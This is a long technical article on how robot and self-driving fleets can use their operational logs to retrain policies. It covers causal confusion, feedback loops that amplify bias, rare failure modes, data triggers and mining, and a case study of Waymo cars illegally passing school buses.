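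*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a network that first learns to predict whether the car should be moving. This greatly reduced inertia failures, but cars still sometimes got stuck at traffic lights. The paper suggests that cars get stuck less often in traffic because the movement of other vehicles changes the scene and prompts a new decision. A robot arm waiting beside a stopped conveyor belt would get no such prompt.

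*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes another approach, OREO, which discourages a policy from depending on any one object. A network first learns to assign the same code to similar parts of an image, such as all the paddles or all the score digits. During policy training, each code has a 50% chance of being dropped, which hides every part of the image that shares it. Because the score display is sometimes hidden, the policy has to learn from the ball too.

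On 27 Atari games with the previous action displayed on the screen, OREO averaged 105.6% and plain behavior cloning 73.2%, on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain. In a driving test that used 150 demonstrations, OREO raised the success rate from 43% to 70% for making a single turn and from 18% to 30% for navigating among moving obstacles. OREO only weakens the policy's dependence on the false cue, as Pfrommer and colleagues point out, and doesn't identify the cue.

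### What operational data adds

These remedies mostly work with existing recordings. A fleet can also collect new data while the policy is in control, and there is a good argument that this should break the link between a false cue and the action.

A policy that acts on a false cue reaches states where the cue no longer matches the right action. For example, a car that stays stopped because its speed is zero produces many frames in which the speed is zero, the light is green and the right action is to go. If someone records the right action in those states, the cue stops predicting it, and training will favor a better rule. But if the log records only what the policy did, the cue predicts the recorded action even better than before.

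Suppose the arm at depot A waits for packages to arrive. The demonstrations include 1,000 steps at which the arm was still a moment earlier. In 950 of them there is no package within reach and the operator keeps the arm still. In the other 50 a package has just arrived and the operator moves the arm. The cloned policy learns to stay still whenever it was still, and sits in front of waiting packages for 500 steps. Adding those steps to the training set has opposite effects depending on whose action goes with them:

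| Training data | Arm stays still after being still | Arm moves when a package is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 95% | 100% |
| With 500 steps and the policy's own actions | 97% | 9% |
| With 500 steps and an operator's actions | 63% | 100% |

In the original data, checking whether a package was waiting would have been enough to predict every action. That rule no longer works in the retraining data, which record the policy's own actions, because the arm does nothing in most steps where a package is waiting. The false cue is now more strongly correlated with the arm's actions, and almost no evidence of the real cause remains.

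Discarding failed episodes would remove many of these idle steps, but perhaps not all, and it wouldn't add examples of the arm moving. If the arm sits for 99 steps and then moves by chance, the episode may still succeed, and cloning it adds 99 examples of waiting for every example of moving. A method that penalizes delay does better. RECAP, which subtracts a point for each step, would give a second of pointless waiting an advantage of about −50.

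The argument also applies only to cues that depend on the policy's own behavior, because the arm's mistakes can't separate other cues from the right action. If depot A handles only boxes and has its camera on the left, no mistake by the arm will produce a request for a bag or move the camera. Breaking the link between camera position and object type calls for bridging data instead.

### When new labels are necessary

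Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that these failures come from covariate shift, which the policy's own actions produce and amplify, rather than from confusion about causes. The policy in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe everything relevant, so behavior cloning would have learned the right rule from unlimited data covering every state. With limited data or capacity, a network gets most frames right and makes most of its errors in the few where the driver changes what they are doing. Spencer and colleagues report that cloning did reasonably well when they repeated such experiments with better training and different networks.

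For an engineer, the more useful part of their argument concerns what kind of data will fix the problem. They distinguish three situations.

In the easiest one, the policy is capable of matching the expert exactly. More demonstrations and a sufficiently flexible network are then enough.

In the intermediate situation, the policy can't match the expert everywhere, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the policy reaches. Suppose the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Behavior cloning then has the bound

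J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + min(TCuε, T²ε),

where T, u and ε are the length of the episode, the cost of one wrong action and the error rate, as in the analysis of DAgger. For T = 100, u = 1, ε = 0.001 and C = 5, the extra cost is at most 0.5, compared with 10 if nothing limits the mismatch. Giving each demonstrated state a weight equal to how much more often the policy visits it removes C from the bound. If those weights are exact and the weighted error rate is also 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.1.

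Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to find out which states the policy visits. A fleet's log could presumably show this too, even though its recorded actions are wrong. At depot A in the example, the arm is still and a package is waiting in 5% of the demonstrated steps. If that state makes up half of the comparable steps in the log, each of the 50 demonstrations of moving gets a weight of ten. The log then helps correct the policy without anyone having to label the log.

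In the hardest case, the policy can't match the expert and also reaches states the expert never visited, such as a box tipped over when no operator ever tipped one. There are no demonstrations of these states to reweight, so someone has to supply the right actions. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems belong to the intermediate group, but they don't survey robot tasks to support this.

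Both sides agree about one case. If the expert acts on information that the policy can't observe, even unlimited demonstrations may not be enough.

### When the operator knows more than the robot

Suppose an operator at depot B stands beside the belt and can see that 30% of the boxes have a loose bottom flap. The operator lifts those boxes slowly and the others quickly. The robot's camera hangs above the heap, and from there all the boxes look alike.

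In the demonstrations, a slow start always means a loose flap, so a policy that receives its recent actions can predict the rest of the lift from the start. But the start indicates the flap's condition only when the operator controls the lift. The policy has no view of the flap, so it starts 70% of lifts quickly whether or not the flap is loose, then continues those lifts as if the flap were secure.

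In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this a self-delusion, because the model uses its own action as evidence about the world. They illustrate it with five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time, and each of the other four pays out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best machine chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model trained to predict the expert then has to play without knowing which machine is best.

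At first, each machine has a 20% chance of being the best. The model picks one at random. If it treats this pick as though the expert had made it, the chance for that machine rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

Suppose the machine then pays nothing. The estimate should fall from 20% to about 8%, but the model's estimate is still 33%, higher than before it played. In three sample runs by Ortega and colleagues, a model of this kind settled on the best machine in one run and mostly repeated wrong choices in the other two. A model that learned only from the payouts, without treating its own choices as evidence, found the best machine more reliably.

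More demonstrations don't help, because in every one the first action reveals what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues show that the bias remains regardless of the amount of data or the model's capability. They describe learning to act from such demonstrations alone as an open problem, and warn that retraining a model on its own output will only confirm its delusions.

Filtering the robot's episodes by success helps only partly. Suppose slow lifts always work and quick lifts fail whenever the flap is loose. Out of 100 boxes, the policy lifts 30 slowly and 70 quickly, and 49 of the quickly lifted boxes have secure flaps. The new training set contains 79 successes, of which 38% are slow, so the next policy will lift slowly a little more often. But every quick lift in the set still involves a secure flap, because the filter has removed the 21 failures that would have shown that a quick start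 doesn't guarantee one.

The link breaks when an expert labels the correct action after the robot has chosen its own. If the policy has started a quick lift and an operator who sees a loose flap slows it down, the training data will include quick starts followed by slow lifts as well as quick ones. DAgger uses corrections to cover unfamiliar states, but here they are also needed in familiar states to break the link.

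Interventions may work less well for this than DAgger's step-by-step labels. A few moments into a takeover, the recent actions are the operator's own, so they again reveal what the operator knows. The first moments of the takeover probably contain most of the useful information, if the operator reacted quickly enough.

A more direct solution is to give the robot the missing information, for example with a second camera below the belt. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion has little effect when observations already reveal most of what the expert knows. An engineer could therefore ask operators why they intervened and check whether their reasons refer to anything the robot can sense.

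### How a bias grows over several rounds

A small bias in one version of a policy enters the training data for the next. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) works out how much such a bias can grow in models that label data, such as software that tags photographs. In each round, the training set gains m examples labeled by humans and k examples labeled by the current model. Engineers then train a new model on everything collected so far.

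The bias can be any measurable tendency, such as the share of images that the model tags as dogs. The calibration error d is the most by which a model's share can differ, on average, from the share in its own training set. If d doesn't increase as the training set grows, the model's share never drifts from that of the original human labels by more than

((m + k) / m) × d.

With m = 100, k = 900 and d = 0.01, the limit is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. If people would label 50% of the images as dogs, the share the model labels as dogs will stay between 40% and 60%, no matter how many rounds follow.

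The drift has a limit because fresh human labels lower the average. Suppose the training set has already drifted by 0.09. The model adds 0.01, so its 900 new labels have a drift of 0.10. The 100 human labels have none, so the average over all 1,000 is again 0.09 and the drift stops growing. With no human labels, m is 0 and there is no limit.

The drift can take many rounds to reach that level. If the training set starts with 1,000 human labels, the theorem's more detailed form allows a drift of about 0.027 after ten rounds and 0.041 after a hundred, because the older data dilute the new labels. If engineers trained only on the latest 1,000 examples, the same reasoning gives 0.069 after ten rounds. Keeping old human data therefore slows the drift considerably.

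In experiments, the outcome depended mainly on the initial calibration error. One image classifier started with 50,000 images, half of them dogs, and gained 5,000 more in each round. After 90 rounds in which the model labeled 80% of the new images, its share of dog predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The bias grew even though overall accuracy improved by 1.6 points.

A model that labeled people's roles in photographs was much less stable. In a set of activities where about 70% of the images were labeled female, the model predicted "female" 90% of the time before retraining. After sixteen rounds of retraining, that rate rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. With such a large initial error, even having humans supply half of the new labels did little to stop the bias from growing.

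The limit can also be exceeded when its assumptions don't hold. Taori and Hashimoto had a language model complete sentences and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled from its predicted probabilities, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely text, the average count rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the calculated limit.

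### Two good grips

Whether a policy samples actions or always chooses the most likely one matters for robots too. Suppose an arm can grip a box equally well at its left or right end, and operators choose the left 60% of the time. A policy that samples from what it has learned will also grip the left end about 60% of the time, so the next training set will look much like the last. But if the policy always takes the most common action, it will grip the left end every time.

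That policy has a calibration error of 0.4. With m = 100 and k = 900, the theorem's limit is 4, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1. If the training set began with 1,000 demonstrations, left grips make up 78% of it after one round and 90% after five. The robot hasn't become worse at lifting boxes, so its success rate may not change. The problem appears when another package blocks the left end and the policy has been trained on few recent examples of gripping the right.

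The theorem applies to robots only in part, because it assumes that the inputs stay the same. Tagging software doesn't affect which photographs people take, but a robot's actions determine much of what it sees next. If the arm keeps removing boxes with a free left end, the boxes that remain will more often be blocked on that side. The policy then encounters more situations that need the right-hand grip while examples of that grip are disappearing from its data. The theorem doesn't cover this shift, so 0.10 isn't a safe limit for a robot with the same m, k and d.

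Robot errors are also easier to catch than wrong photo tags, because a failed grip usually leaves a dropped package, while a wrong tag enters the training set unchecked. Outcome labels can therefore stop some errors from spreading, even without human actions. But they can't keep a rarer, useful grip in the data when a more common grip also succeeds, because both are labeled as successes.

Training on rewards can even favor the more common of two equally good actions. Suppose a policy grips an object's left end in 50 of 100 attempts and its right end in 30. Both grips always succeed, and the other 20 attempts fail. Cloning the successes keeps the ratio of left to right grips at five to three. Many reinforcement learning methods instead raise an action's probability each time it succeeds, so the left grip gets 50 increases and the right grip gets 30. This widens the gap, and the next batch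 of attempts contains even more left grips. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports this cycle in a small artificial task with three correct answers, where the probability eventually concentrated on the answer the model was most likely to give at the start.

### Tests of narrowing in robot policies

Robot policies may repeat themselves even before retraining begins. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *SIME*, trained a policy on 20 demonstrations of a simulated task with a can, then ran it ten times from each of 1,000 starting states. In about 91% of those states, it either succeeded all ten times or failed all ten. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, this would happen in only about 11% of states. Jin and colleagues conclude that the policy tries much the same approach each time. Its successes then come mostly from situations it has already mastered, so retraining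 on them adds little.

Adding noise to the network's internal representation of the scene increased the variety, and reducing that noise as each movement took shape kept the final action precise. The share of all-or-nothing states fell to 44%. The retraining data included only successes from states where the policy usually failed. On five simulated tasks, one round of retraining raised success by about 16.1% on average, roughly twice the baseline method's gain.

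*Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) studied how reinforcement learning affects variety in a toy task with several equally good goals, starting with a policy that reached all of them. One existing training method immediately narrowed the policy to a single goal, and another gradually narrowed it to a few. The paper's own method has an adjustable limit on how far training can move the policy from the original. Tight limits preserved variety but reduced performance somewhat, while a loose one led to a single goal.

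Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, reward a robot for keeping its alternatives. The policy receives a code, such as 1 or 2, and a second network tries to identify the code from the states the robot visits. The reward gains a term proportional to

log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of choosing code z and q(z | s) is the second network's estimate after observing state s. With two equally likely codes, the term is 0 if both lead to the same grip, because the network can only guess. If one leads to the left grip and the other to the right, and the network identifies them with 95% confidence, the term is log(0.95 / 0.5), or about 0.64.

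At first, training uses only this term, so that the policy separates its existing behaviors before the task reward can push it toward one of them. On a range of simulated tasks, the method was at least as successful as standard reinforcement learning and preserved more variety. But it doesn't distinguish useful alternatives from pointless ones, so it depends on the original demonstrations containing useful ones.

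Retraining does not always narrow the range of starting states from which a robot can succeed. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) measured this range for a robot arm on tasks involving objects, a drawer, a slider and a light. It plotted the successful starting states on a two-dimensional map and calculated the area of the smallest convex boundary around them. The area grew from 79.7 to 94.5 over three rounds of self-training, an increase of about 19%. A few successes at the edges can enlarge such a boundary even if many states inside it still lead to failure. The measurement also doesn't capture how many ways the arm can do a task, so a policy could widen its range of starting states while using the same grip every time.

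## Why logs contain few of the failures that matter

As a policy improves, its logs contain fewer failures. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time fails in about 100 of every 1,000 episodes, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails in about one. The remaining failures can be the hardest to fix, because few recordings show them and even fewer show what the robot should have done.

### Rare failures, new conditions and small errors

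Suppose that at depot A, a loose packing strap on one box occasionally snags on the box beneath it. The arm lifts as usual, the second box comes up too, and both fall. If this happens once in 10,000 picks and the rate stays the same from year to year, it is a rare failure mode. Snagged straps, like the sleeved tubes, appear in the log, but very rarely.

Logs also lack failures caused by new conditions. If a supplier starts shipping goods in mesh bags that suction cups can't hold, the old logs contain no mesh bags, however many episodes they cover. But examples accumulate quickly once the bags arrive. If they make up 10% of an arm's 2,000 daily picks, the first day supplies 200 examples, so the problem is then to react fast enough.

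Logs contain many small errors from the start. A robot arm may grip 40% of boxes two centimeters off-center and still deliver nearly all of them. An error like this matters when it coincides with something unusual, such as a very heavy box.

The frequency of a failure mode is how often the situation occurs multiplied by how often the policy fails in it. If straps snag in one pick out of 5,000 and the arm drops the boxes in half of those picks, the failure rate is one in 10,000. The log then contains as many successes with snagged straps as failures, so a method that uses failures to search for similar successes can find some. If the arm drops the boxes every time a strap snags, the log contains no similar successes.

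### How many episodes it takes

If a failure strikes independently with probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing it at least once in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each episode, the chance of seeing it at least once is only 63% after 10,000 episodes and reaches 95% after about 30,000. One example is seldom enough to train on, and a log would need 500,000 episodes to contain 50 examples on average. A log of that size would usually contain between about 36 and 64.

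Those 50 examples make up 0.01% of an unweighted training set. If training processes 256 episodes at a time, a snagged strap appears on average once every 39 batches. Even if the policy's loss is 100 times higher on these picks than on ordinary ones, they contribute about 1% of the total loss. Doubling the log adds 50 more examples, which may help a large network, but doesn't change their share.

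If a failure has not occurred in n episodes, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p. After 3,000 picks without the failure, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 such picks, and a single failure along the way raises the total to about 47,000.

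The rule assumes that the policy and its surroundings stay the same. Strictly, the count starts again when engineers deploy a new version, and 30,000 clean picks at depot A do not guarantee reliable picking at depot B.

Many rare failure modes are harder to deal with than one. Suppose an arm has 200 failure modes, each striking once in 100,000 picks, for a total failure rate of 0.2%. In 30,000 picks it will fail about 60 times, which is enough to estimate the total rate fairly well. But those failures will come from only about 52 of the modes. If engineers fix all 52 perfectly, the failure rate will drop to about 0.15%. In the next 30,000 picks, engineers will find only about 38 more modes, so each round takes the same amount of robot time but leads to fewer fixes.

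### The skeptical argument

Chris Paxton's essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* (2026) makes a general case against relying on operational data. Paxton estimates that most real tasks require a success rate of 97% to 99.9% or higher. A robot that customers will accept therefore rarely fails, and the failures worth learning from become harder to find as the policy improves. In Paxton's example, the success rate of a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months, so its failures fell from 98 to 20 per 1,000 attempts.

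The easiest way to reach such rates is to constrain the task. An engineer can keep the lighting constant, limit the range of objects and put each part in the same place. Driving companies constrain their task too. In a 2026 recall letter, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had added weather restrictions because its cars might drive into standing water on fast roads. NHTSA wrote in another letter that Waymo had also restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones. Both were interim measures while the company worked on the software. These restrictions make the cars safer, but cars that stay off the freeway don't record any freeway construction zones.

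Paxton argues that the logs therefore hold little that is new. To show how much they leave out, he counts the possible configurations of a simple scene. Describing the position of a two-armed mobile robot takes 18 numbers, and each object adds six. With only ten possible values for each number, a scene with one object has 10²⁴ configurations, and a scene with ten objects has 10⁷⁸, close to the number of atoms in the known universe. A robot that repeats one constrained task visits a tiny fraction of these configurations.

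When a deployed robot does meet something new, it records one instance and goes back to ordinary work, so it never fully explores the failure mode. One dropped box with a snagged strap doesn't show what happens with a longer strap, a heavier box or a strap on the other side. Current training methods often need a lot of data on such a rare case before the policy handles it.

Paxton concludes that most deployments supply too little novelty to improve a policy's general abilities, and too few failures and corrections to improve it at a reasonable pace. He adds that for tightly constrained industrial tasks, engineers can collect all the data they need before deployment, so they don't need the retraining loop.

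The number of configurations is the weakest part of the argument. A policy that can lift a box in two nearby positions can usually lift it in the positions between them, and Paxton notes that the useful regions of the space are relatively limited. There are too many configurations to try them all, but ordinary work may still pass through most of the situations that a particular robot will need to handle.

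### Large fleets, homes and near misses

The premise about rarity concerns the rate of failures, but training also depends on their number, and a large fleet can record many rare failures in a short time. For a mode that strikes once in 10,000 episodes, the waiting times are:

| Fleet | 95% chance of one case | 50 expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| One arm, 2,000 picks a day | 15 days | 250 days |
| The 96 robots packaging phones, 9,834 episodes a day | 3 days | 51 days |
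| Amazon's Robin arms, 5 million picks a day | 9 minutes | 2.4 hours |

A robot fleet as large as Amazon's would record many snagged straps, and the hard part would be finding them in the log. Few fleets are anywhere near that size.

Paxton makes an exception for driving because it is a single task valuable enough to justify collecting data almost without end. But he argues that volume alone has not been enough even there, since Tesla's millions of miles did not produce a working robotaxi and the company went on to collect interventions from cars with people in them.

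Homes are another exception, because each one has different furniture, objects and habits. Paxton mentions Weave Robotics and 1X, whose staff can take remote control of a robot in a customer's home when it can't do a task. The resulting data covers a new situation and includes a human's correction, but he considers waiting for robots to need help an excruciating way to gather data. He expects the problem to ease as the number of robots grows, if they do interesting work and their owners share the data.

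Nomagic, a robotics company, takes the opposite view. It argues that companies achieve the last stretch of reliability, to 99.9% and above, in deployment rather than in pretraining, because "the long tail only reveals itself in production". Nomagic has a commercial interest in this view, but Paxton doesn't address the fact that deployment can be the only way to discover a problem, even when it is a poor way to collect 50 examples of it. Nobody at depot A would have thought to stage a snagged strap before one caused a drop.

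The two sides are partly discussing different goals. A policy would learn little about new tasks from the logs of a thousand identical arms in identical depots, but it could become much more reliable at the task it already performs.

Near misses add more examples. If boxes slip without falling 20 times as often as they fall, 500,000 picks with 50 drops also contain 1,000 slips. A slip may be more useful than a drop, because the recording includes whatever movement saved the box. But engineers have to check that slips and drops have the same causes. If boxes slip mostly because of dusty cardboard but fall mostly because of snagged straps, engineers would learn little about the drops from the 1,000 slips.

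### Why recording only incidents is not enough

A robot can't keep everything it records. Sinha and colleagues argue that it isn't enough to hold the last minute or so in a temporary buffer and save it when something goes wrong, because engineers design a reliable system to fail rarely, even when its learned parts often make errors. When the system compensates for an error, no incident occurs, so the robot doesn't save the recording of that error.

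Suppose the arm at depot A locates each package by combining ten images, and its detector misses the package in one image out of 200. In 1,000 picks, or 10,000 images, the detector makes about 50 mistakes, but the arm may not drop anything because the other images make up for them. In that case, a system that saves its image buffer only after drops would record none of the 50. Six of them might come from the ten images of one transparent bag, which the detector could miss in all ten on a day with more glare.

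Engineers can instead put triggers on the robot, which are rules that save a stretch of data when certain signs appear, whether or not the episode fails. At the depot, a trigger might respond to a sudden loss of suction, a weight that doesn't match the package's label, or a package that the detector finds, loses and finds again. Suppose a weight trigger fires on 0.5% of 500,000 picks and catches 40 of the 50 snagged straps. Of the 2,500 recordings saved, 1.6% show a snagged strap, compared with 0.01% of the full log, and a random sample of the same size would probably contain none.

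A trigger finds only what its designers thought to look for. Saving a small random sample as well can help them notice other problems and measure how common each situation is in ordinary work.

Silent comparison, often called shadow mode, needs less foresight. The robot runs a new model alongside the current one on the same observations, but only the current model's actions reach the motors. The software saves the moments when the two models disagree strongly. If the new model would have gripped a box on the opposite side, an engineer can judge from the recording which grip was better.

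Comparing a new model's choices with the old model's logged actions is reliable only until the two differ. After that, the logged images show the results of the old model's action, so they can't be used to tell whether the new model's choice would have worked. Two models trained on nearly the same data may also make the same mistake. If both would lift a snagged box straight up, for example, the comparison would not flag the error.

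Mining means searching a fleet's stored data for more cases like a known one, for example by comparing images or by running a classifier trained to recognize straps. False alarms are a serious problem because the target is so rare. A classifier that detects 99% of snagged straps and wrongly flags 1% of other picks would return about 50 real cases and 5,000 false ones from 500,000 episodes. Someone would then have to review about 100 recordings for each snagged strap. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about 11.

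Searching logs for a situation is often better than searching for a failure, because it also finds the cases where the robot succeeded. For example, a search for straps finds the times the arm freed the strap as well as the times it dropped the box.

### Rebuilding logged events in simulation

Paxton points out that one failure doesn't show the range of conditions that cause that kind of failure. To explore more of them, engineers can reconstruct the scene in simulation from the log, with the positions, shapes and movements of the objects, and then change it. Combining ten strap lengths, ten box weights and five snagging positions turns one recorded drop into 500 test cases. Engineers can then train the policy on these cases without breaking anything.

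In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder, who works at Physical Intelligence, expects the winning approach to be building simulations from real scenes, applying reinforcement learning there, and transferring the policy back to real robots. Vedder specifies traditional simulators, which calculate physics from programmed equations. Vedder's reasoning starts from language models, which first learned by imitating text from the web, where almost every new page contained something new. They later became more reliable through reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding. Robots have no store of recordings comparable to the web, and Vedder considers it untenable for people to correct a policy on every new task until it is good enough.

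This case rests largely on an analogy with mathematics, where a program can check an answer exactly. A simulated strap may stretch, slip or tear differently from a real one, so reinforcement learning might find a movement that frees the strap only in the simulator. The approach should work best where the relevant physics is simple, or where the mistake is in a decision rather than in delicate contact.

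Driving is closer to that case, but other road users react to what the vehicle does. If the simulated cars only repeat their recorded paths, and the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the car behind may hit the vehicle. The simulator therefore needs a model of how other drivers would have reacted, and errors in that model can hide a real danger or create a false one.

### What repeating a rare case teaches

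Once engineers have found a few rare cases, the simplest way to increase their weight in training is to repeat them. However, the model can then learn a spurious cue from those few examples instead of the skill it lacks.

Suppose the depots' log of 500,000 episodes contains five in which an operator frees a snagged strap by pulling the box slowly sideways. All five come from one afternoon at depot B, when a blue pallet stood behind the belt. The pallet also appears in 500 ordinary picks. Engineers weight each of the five episodes by 2,000, so together they make up about 2% of training.

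Before the change, a slow sideways pull was the right action in 5 of the 505 episodes with a blue pallet, or 1%. Afterwards those 5 episodes carry 10,000 units of weight and the other 500 carry 500, so the sideways pull is the right action in 95% of the weighted data with a blue pallet. A policy can do well on those 5 episodes by looking for the pallet, which is much larger in the image than a strap. It may then pull ordinary boxes sideways whenever a blue pallet is in view, and still lift snagged boxes straight up at depot A.

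Weighting the five cases more heavily added no variety. The policy still trains on the same five straps on the same boxes, in the same light, handled by the same operator. Five cases from five depots would be much more useful, because the surroundings would predict the action less well. If the log doesn't contain such cases, staging a few snagged straps elsewhere may help more than waiting another month for them to occur.

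### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that displays its stop signals. In the fall of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too soon. This failure is well documented and led to a software fix.

Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and made it drive on.

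Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July. According to Waymo, the behavior around stopped school buses appeared only with the August release, so the earlier logs could not have contained an example. An update can create a rare failure as well as remove one. Running the new release silently beside the old one might have exposed the difference, but only if the cars encountered enough stopped school buses, and schools are mostly closed in the summer.

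The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo traces the first known event to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring caught this event, but a recorder that saved only crashes would have missed it, because there was no collision. There was no citation either. In October, Waymo's engineers analyzed a rise in such events and found the cause.

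NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of a single media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

Austin's school district had an independent record because its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated November 20, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the count began with the first week of classes in August. Any violations before mid-September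 would be hard to blame on a release that most cars didn't yet have, so there may have been more than one cause from the start.

Waymo installed its fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo's report also describes other improvements around school buses but doesn't mention retraining on the recorded cases. The episode is therefore evidence about finding and fixing rare failures in a fleet, and only indirectly about retraining.

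Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the company wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. Five of the district's 19 violations came after that date, but some of those cars may not have received the fix yet. By mid-January the total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more in eight weeks, of which perhaps five were school weeks. The old rate would have produced seven or eight. Even if the rate had not changed, five or fewer violations would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so these numbers are too small to show whether the fix reduced it.

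At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the preliminary report on the incident from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

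The outcome was the same as in the fall, but the failure mode was different, and changing the software's priorities could not have prevented it. Simulating the driving software alone wouldn't have reproduced the failure either, because a person made the mistake. The event would also be dangerous as training data, because if engineers used the assistants' answers as labels, a model would learn from this one that a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms is not signaling.

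Waymo also deliberately collected new data. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company said it had worked with the school district to record various light patterns and conditions, and had seen "material improvement". Such sessions can supply variety that the fleet might take months to encounter.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the fix was adequate. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that it covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also examine what caused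 the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the period afterwards was much longer. If 40 of 100 incidents happened in the nine weeks between the wide release and the end of the update, and the other 60 in the about 36 school weeks since, the rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.7. The number of encounters with buses has probably changed too, since The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo had started operating in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio by early March 2026.

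Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. The strength of that evidence depends on how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered. By the rule of three, even 3,000 encounters without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate as high as one in 1,000. The first event Waymo identified never led to a citation, so citations also undercount violations.

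## How to choose which data to store, label and train on

The 96 robots that practiced packaging phones recorded 9,834 episodes in one day. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives a figure of about 1.58 GB per episode for this task, which makes the day's total roughly 15.5 TB. The site's 30-gigabit connection to the cloud could upload that in a little over an hour. A 1-gigabit connection would need about 35 hours, so a depot that relied on one would fall further behind every day. Watching every episode once, at two and a half minutes each, would take a person even longer, about 410 hours.

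### Storing, labeling and training

Engineers have to decide which episodes to store, which to label and which to train on. One rule is unlikely to suit all three decisions, because they come at different times and some are easier to undo than others.

The first choice is which episodes to store, because a deleted episode cannot be recovered. In the 96-robot system, each robot holds an episode until an operator marks it as a success or a failure, then sends it as a single record. Successes enter a buffer that drops old episodes as new ones arrive. The system uses failures only as temporary search queries. If a robot's control software fails partway through an episode, the system discards the unfinished episode. This keeps the training data consistent, but such a fault can occur when an arm reaches a joint limit, and engineers might want to see how the policy moved it there.

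Labeling takes people's time, and supplying the right action at every step usually takes at least as long as the episode. People can do this work days later if the recording is stored.

The choice of training data is the easiest to reverse, because an episode left out of this round can go into the next. When engineers make this choice, they also know the episode's outcome and may know the correct actions, so they can use selection rules that were impossible earlier.

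### Three rules and six picks

An uncertainty rule selects the episodes on which the model's predictions are least certain. A novelty rule selects those that differ most from the episodes already chosen. An influence rule selects those estimated to improve the policy's performance most.

To see how the rules differ, imagine that operators at depot A took over in six picks and completed them correctly. Engineers want to add three of the six to the training set. The numbers are invented:

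| Pick | Uncertainty (0 to 1) | Estimated gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh bag | 0.90 | 0.6 points |
| Second mesh bag | 0.88 | 0.6 points |
| Third mesh bag | 0.87 | 0.6 points |
| Ordinary box on a new green belt | 0.50 | 0 points |
| Box with a snagged strap | 0.40 | 0.3 points |
| Soft bag, requested with a box beside it | 0.05 | 0.8 points |

The uncertainty rule selects the three mesh bags, but they are nearly identical, so the second and third add little once the first is in the training set.

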